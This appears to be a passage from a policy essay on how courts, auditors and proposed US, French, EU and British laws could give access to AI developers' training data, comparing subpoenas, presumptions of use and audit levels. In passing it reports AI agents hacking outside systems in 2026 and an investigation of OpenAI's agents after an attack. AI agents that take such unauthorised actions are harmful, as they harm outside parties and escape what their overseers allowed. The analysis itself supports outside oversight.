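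But UK copyright law applies only to copying in the UK, and Getty had no evidence that Stability had trained the model there. Getty dropped the training claim during the trial in June 2025. Its remaining copyright claim was that the model itself was an infringing copy. The High Court rejected that claim in November because the model did not store the pictures. Getty won only a small part of its trademark claim, over generated images that showed its watermarks.

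The missing evidence was about where the training took place. Even the full dataset would not have shown this, but server records might have, so auditors have a reason to ask for logs of the training run as well as the data.

### How far lawsuits can replace audits

Discovery gives plaintiffs powers that most auditors lack. The developer cannot choose its investigator or end the investigation on its own. Its employees have to answer questions under oath, and a judge can order further searches when the first answer looks wrong. The investigators who examined OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack had none of these powers.

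A court opens training data only to someone with a viable claim. Lawyers for Raw Story, a news site, inspected OpenAI's training data in 2024, but that November a judge dismissed the site's claims because it had not shown specific harm. A novelist who only suspects that a company used her book has to sue before she can search the data, and membership inference is unlikely to give her firm evidence about a single book. A proposed law, the TRAIN Act, would let her subpoena the company without suing first.

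Few plaintiffs can afford a case like this one. The New York Times Company reported about $11 million in AI litigation costs for 2024. Inspections of OpenAI's data took place in one room in San Francisco, so the newspapers repeatedly sent lawyers and experts across the country.

The copyright claim also limits what inspectors look for. Lawyers for the Times can search for its articles, but they have no reason to measure how a filter treats African American English or to look for instructions for making weapons. Even if they noticed such a problem, the confidentiality rules could prevent them from reporting it.

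Outsiders often learn little from what the plaintiffs find. According to Debevoise, when a California court ordered OpenAI to produce a complete dataset in 2025, it agreed to seal the dataset's size and technical specifications. In the Times case, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved a category of evidence marked "attorneys' eyes only". A researcher wanting to check the newspapers' results would have to obtain access separately.

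A settlement can end the investigation. When Anthropic settled with the authors suing it, it avoided a trial at which they would have presented their evidence in public, and it agreed to destroy the pirated files it had downloaded. The authors had good reason to accept the money, since they were suing for compensation and had no duty to inform the public.

### What auditors could copy

Auditors could adopt much of Anthropic's inspection protocol. Under the Illinois Act, a developer may restrict its auditor's notes, but Anthropic let its opponents in a lawsuit take notes that its own lawyers should not read. The protocol's inventory of the data, provision for extra software and five-day deadline for objecting to extracts would also help auditors. A regulator would have to settle disputes instead of a judge, preferably within days.

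An audit version of the protocol would also have to guarantee auditors computing power, let their searches run overnight, and provide a backup of their results that the developer cannot erase, perhaps held in encrypted form by the regulator. The protocol allows extracts only for court papers, so the audit version would have to let auditors use them in reports.

A law could also require developers to name an employee who knows the data and must answer the auditor's questions. Monaco's two sessions suggest that it should penalise evasive answers and require the employee to prepare.

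Finally, regulators could use the adverse inference when a developer cannot support a claim. Cen and Alur's idea of letting the law decide who bears the burden of proof would allow this even without evidence of bad intent. A developer that had deleted the text its weapons filter rejected would then have to prove some other way that the filter worked.

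## Bills and proposals for stronger access

The TRAIN Act, a US bill, would let a novelist demand a developer's training records without suing first. Other proposals would require developers to give training data to the government, presume that they used a work unless they prove otherwise, or require them to disclose the copyrighted works they used. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Most of them would give the novelist little if the developer has lost its records.

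### A subpoena without a lawsuit

Senators Peter Welch, Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Adam Schiff introduced the *TRAIN Act* (2025) in July 2025. Representatives Madeleine Dean and Nathaniel Moran followed with a House version in January 2026, according to Mondaq's *New House Bill on AI Transparency Aims to Pull Back the Curtain*. The bill would create a special subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence:

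1. Sworn belief. The copyright owner swears that she believes in good faith that the developer trained a generative AI model on at least one of her works. The bill calls this belief "subjective", so she apparently needs no proof. She also swears that she will use the records only to protect her rights.
2. Court clerk. She files this statement and a draft subpoena with the clerk of any federal district court. If the paperwork is in order, the clerk signs. No judge assesses her suspicion.
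3. Records. The developer must "expeditiously" hand over copies of the works of hers that it used, or records that identify them "with certainty". The bill sets no deadline in days.
4. Confidentiality. She may not pass the material to anyone else without authorisation or consent.
5. Refusal. If the developer does not comply, she can ask a court to enforce the subpoena. The failure also creates a presumption that the developer copied her work, which it can overturn with evidence.

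Copyright owners have no reliable way to confirm that a company used their work, according to the Office of Senator Peter Welch's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025* (2025). The same office (2024) called an earlier version of the bill "narrow" and said its drafters had copied the process from one used against internet piracy.

The novelist would no longer have to rely on membership inference to find out whether a developer used her book, and she would not have to register her copyright before asking.

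However, the developer itself would search the data. The bill does not require it to describe its method or let the novelist inspect the data, so she could not easily check a reply that it found nothing. A judge could question Meta's low count of magazine issues because the plaintiffs had already sued, but the novelist would have to go to court to raise the same doubt.

The bill also defines a developer as someone who both builds or modifies a model and works on its training data. An organisation that only publishes datasets, as LAION did with LAION-5B, therefore seems to fall outside the definition. A company that fine-tunes another company's model is covered, but it may never have had the pretraining data.

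The presumption would settle only whether the developer copied the book, so the developer could still argue fair use, as Anthropic and Meta did with some success. And because copyright owners may ask only about their own works, the subpoena would not help an auditor who wants to study bias or weapons filters.

### Submitting data to the government

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, expressly covers training data. It would have the Energy Department run a seven-year programme to test AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in Illinois.

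Under section 4, developers must take part in the programme and provide the materials it needs when the Energy Secretary asks for them. These may include the system's code and weights, "data used to train" it, and detailed information about the training. A developer that does not comply is barred from releasing the system, even as a free download, and faces a fine of at least $1 million a day.

Refusing for a month would therefore cost a developer at least $30 million. At the minimum rate, the fines would take about four years to reach the $1.5 billion that Anthropic paid to settle with authors. The ban on release is probably a stronger deterrent than the fines for a developer with something to hide.

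The main limit on data requests is that the programme must need the data. The programme would study risks such as loss of control, use as a weapon, deception by AI systems and "significant erosion of civil liberties". Officials could plausibly ask for the data to check whether a developer had removed weapons-related text, but they would have difficulty justifying a search for one novelist's book.

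As under the EU's AI Act, officials might not get the text that a filter rejected. They could still request the filter's code and error rates as information about the training. The bill does not require developers to keep any of this material, and it does not specify whether officials would receive a copy of the data or inspect it at the company.

Outsiders would learn little from the programme. It would arrange independent assessments "to the extent feasible", but these would be classified, and the bill leaves unclear whether the assessors could see the training data. The developer would get a report on its system and Congress would get a yearly plan for federal oversight, but the bill does not require public versions of these documents.

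Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's AI evaluation bill requires developers to submit materials only on request. But *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) said developers would have to submit information before deploying a system, and presented this as "real transparency".

The sponsors pressed for a vote in September 2026, after AI agents hacked outside systems (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections.

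The same month, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to give a new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department access to each model at least 45 days before release. Developers would also have to write safety plans and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Fines could reach $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026).

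None of these duties concerns training data. The board could set enforceable technical standards and might use them to require records of datasets and filters, but a developer could object that Congress had given the board access only to models. Warner's earlier Secure A.I. Development Act also focused on the model and would have required developers to send weights and technical details to the National Security Agency at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026).

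On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass the September bill without a formal vote, which requires every senator's consent. Senator Ted Cruz objected.

### Presuming that a developer used a work

The TRAIN Act's presumption applies only when a developer fails to answer a subpoena. Lawmakers in France and the European Parliament have proposed presumptions that do not depend on a request.

In December 2025, the French senator Laure Darcos and several colleagues introduced a bill that would presume a company had used a protected work if some indication made this plausible. The company would then have to prove that it had not. In March 2026, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a presumption against AI providers that do not fully meet their transparency duties. The Parliament's resolution is not binding, and the French bill must pass both chambers.

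The effect of the French proposal depends on what counts as an indication that a work was used. A court hardly needs a presumption if a chatbot reproduces three pages of a novel. But if the novel's presence on a pirate website is enough, almost every published author could claim the presumption. A useful middle case would be an author whose book is in LibGen's catalogue suing a developer known to have downloaded LibGen.

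A presumption also changes who loses when a developer keeps poor records. Suppose 1,000 novelists sue a developer that has lost its dataset, and 700 of their books were in it. Under the ordinary rule, novelists without other evidence lose, even if their books were among the 700. Under the presumption, all 1,000 establish that the developer used their books, including the 300 whose books were not in the dataset.

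The best argument for accepting the second kind of error is that only the developer, not the novelist, could have prevented it by logging the sources of the training data. A developer that had made a cryptographic commitment to its files before training could at least search those files for the book.

Some developers would still suffer for losing records that no law had required them to keep. Lawmakers could reduce this unfairness by applying the presumption only to datasets that developers assemble after the law takes effect. That would protect small developers with old models, but it would not help authors whose books companies have already used.

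Like the TRAIN Act's presumption, the European proposals would not by themselves prove infringement. A developer could admit using a book and still rely on the EU's exception for text and data mining.

### Britain's postponed disclosure duty

In 2025, the House of Lords voted several times to amend a data bill so that AI developers would have to tell copyright owners which works they had used. Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House, led the effort. The government opposed the amendments and the House of Commons rejected them. The resulting Act only required ministers to report on the issue.

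The government published that report in March 2026 and postponed a decision. *Protect creators' rights*, a petition by Phelan, then asked for a similar duty to disclose, with enough detail for creators to identify their works. In August it passed 10,000 signatures, the threshold for an official reply.

In its reply of 27 August, the government acknowledged that more transparency could help rightsholders assert their rights. But it had found disagreement over what developers should disclose and how, and was examining "best practice on input transparency" in a wider review. It said any legal duty would have to be useful in practice as well as "workable and proportionate". It gave no date for a decision and proposed no penalty.

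Voluntary best practice would probably change little. Most companies in the 2025 transparency index disclosed little about how they acquired their data. A legal duty in Britain would also need to cover where training took place, which Getty could not show.

US senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford want the Federal Trade Commission to enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026).

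| Proposal | Sponsors | Status in early December 2026 | Consequence of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIN Act | Welch, Blackburn, Hawley and Schiff; Dean and Moran in the House | Introduced in both chambers, not passed | Court enforcement and a presumption of copying |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley and Blumenthal | Introduced, not passed | At least $1 million a day and a ban on release |
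| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | Schatz and Warner | Blocked by Cruz in September | Up to $250,000 per violation per day |
| French presumption of use | Darcos and other senators | Bill, not law | The developer must disprove use |
| EU presumption of use | European Parliament | Non-binding request to the Commission | The developer must disprove use |
| British disclosure duty | Kidron and others in the House of Lords | Rejected in 2025, now part of a government review | Not settled |

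The American bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

### What researchers would add

Matulionyte argues in *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency*, a 2026 law review article, that rightsholders need to know whether and how a developer has used their work, or will use it, to negotiate a licence as well as to sue. An author is in a better position to negotiate before the training run than after it, but the TRAIN Act covers only works that a developer has already used.

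Matulionyte examines three ways to provide the information: publishing datasets, publishing summaries of them, and having an outside body certify them. She finds that each can suit some datasets but not others, because of problems with effectiveness, cost, privacy and trade secrets. She proposes a more flexible framework, with an emphasis on accountability and a view of copyright law as a whole.

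Her finding is a reason to give different people different information. A developer could publish the titles of books it bought and scanned without exposing anyone's private life. It could also answer an author's question about one work without revealing its other sources. Developers should not publish users' conversations, but a summary would not describe them adequately, so only a regulator or auditor bound to confidentiality should read them.

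Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to verify developers' safety and security claims using non-public information. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much readers can trust the result. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them.

| Level | What it offers | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best that outside assessors currently do | Recommended as a baseline for all frontier developers |
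| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of the whole company | Recommended soon for the leading developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

This scale would make it harder for a developer to present a review of its memos as a full audit. Only the highest level would rule out serious deception, which shows how far current methods are from proving that a dataset is complete.

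Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access that matches the level of audit they aim for. This could include the model's internals, the training process, governance records, staff interviews, and records of how the company divided its computing power. For the most sensitive material, part of the audit team could work on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise files that the auditors are not allowed to read.

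The computing records could help auditors notice missing data. Training a standard language model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. If the records show 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with 70 billion parameters, the developer must have trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. If the developer shows the auditor only 12 trillion, the auditor can ask about the other 3 trillion.

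The developer might answer that it trained the model on some text more than once, which should be recorded in its training logs. The method would also miss small collections. A pirate library of 100,000 books, at 100,000 tokens each, would make up less than 0.1% of the 15 trillion tokens, well within the error of the estimate. Auditors would need download logs or interviews with staff to find it.

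Brundage and colleagues also recommend standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They would create a body to oversee auditors that could withdraw their accreditation. But their plan relies mostly on incentives such as insurance and government contracts, so a developer that does not need either could decline the audit.

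### When the records no longer exist

Suppose a developer says it deleted a dataset from 2023 and kept no record of its contents. A novelist believes her book was in the dataset, and an auditor wants to know whether the developer had removed weapons-related text from it, as the developer claimed.

| Proposal | What the novelist gets | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|
| TRAIN Act | Possibly a presumption of copying | Nothing |
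| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Nothing | Nothing directly, but officials could demand the filter's code and the model |
| Schatz-Warner bill | Nothing | Nothing, though the board could test new models |
| French presumption | A presumption of use, if she has some indication | Nothing |
| European Parliament's presumption | A presumption only if the missing records break a transparency duty | Nothing |
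| British disclosure duty | Probably a statement that the records are missing | The same statement, if it is public |
| Audit proposed by Brundage and colleagues | Nothing directly | Interviews, other records and a stated limit on confidence |

The French proposal would help the novelist most. If she could show that the developer had downloaded a pirate library containing her book, the developer would have to prove that it hadn't used the book, which it could hardly do without records.

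Her position under the TRAIN Act is less certain. She could argue that the developer failed to comply, because the subpoena ordered it to identify her works and it identified none. The developer would answer that it cannot hand over records that do not exist. The developer's argument seems stronger, because the bill relies on the ordinary subpoena rules, which generally cover only documents that the recipient has or controls. If courts agreed, a developer could avoid the presumption by deleting its records before it received a subpoena. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring developers to keep an index of their training data for several years and applying the presumption to those that do not.

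The European Parliament's version has a similar weakness. The EU accepts justified gaps in the summaries for older models, so a developer that admits losing its 2023 records might meet its transparency duty and avoid the presumption.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would cover the old dataset only if the developer had reused it in a system above the 10²⁶ threshold, which was beyond the scale of models in 2023. Officials could then demand the weights, the filter's code and an account of the training. They could test the filter, as an auditor in Illinois might, but the test would not show whether the developer had used the filter in 2023.

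The bill might also give officials more leverage than its sponsors intended. Read literally, it would bar developers from releasing a system if they could not supply data the programme needed, with no exception for lost records. A court might hesitate to enforce that ban against a company that had deleted the data lawfully and in good faith.

### Cost, security and rivals

Developers can reasonably object to the expense of answering thousands of subpoenas, but they could reduce it by combining searches. One pass through the data can look for works from many owners, so a monthly search could cover all the requests received since the last one, if courts accepted a month as "expeditious". Recognising excerpts, translations and scanned pages would take more work.

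An AI company could also misuse the subpoena against a competitor. If it owned the copyright in some manuals, it could swear that it suspected the competitor of training on them, and learn from the reply which version of a collection the competitor had used. The TRAIN Act limits some of this risk. Owners can ask only about their own works and must keep the answer confidential, and a court can punish requests made in bad faith. But bad faith would be hard to prove because the bill requires only a subjective belief. Developers could limit the damage if the law let them confirm that they used a work without revealing the file's name or location.

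Security is a larger concern with the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, because the Energy Department could collect the weights, code and training data of every leading developer. This would give thieves and foreign spies a strong reason to target the department. It oversees the American nuclear weapons laboratories and has long experience of guarding secrets, but inspecting the material at each developer's site would avoid creating a second copy.

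Other critics object to government control itself. *Review* (2025), from the blog Chemical Facility Security News, argues that the bill's information duty and fines would amount to a "de facto regulatory scheme", although the bill presents the programme as a way to inform Congress. *Review* also notes that the bill provides no new funding, which could leave officials with a right to data that they lack the staff to examine. Cruz told the Senate that the Schatz-Warner bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he preferred a role for "independent judges".

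Roll Call reports that Schatz replied to the general case for self-regulation by asking whether companies approaching record stock market launches would put safety before shareholder profit. He told Grube (2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*) that AI agents were already causing harm and that their makers should not regulate themselves. Hawley and Blumenthal likewise wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to Solender. These are good arguments for outside scrutiny, but they do not establish that it must include training data.

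Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups asked Senate leaders to make audits mandatory and independent. They also want any federal law to leave states free to go further. Cruz wants federal standards to address what he calls a patchwork of state laws. A House draft that Mills describes would override state laws on AI development for three years. A law like this passed in 2027 could suspend the Illinois audits before the first one began.
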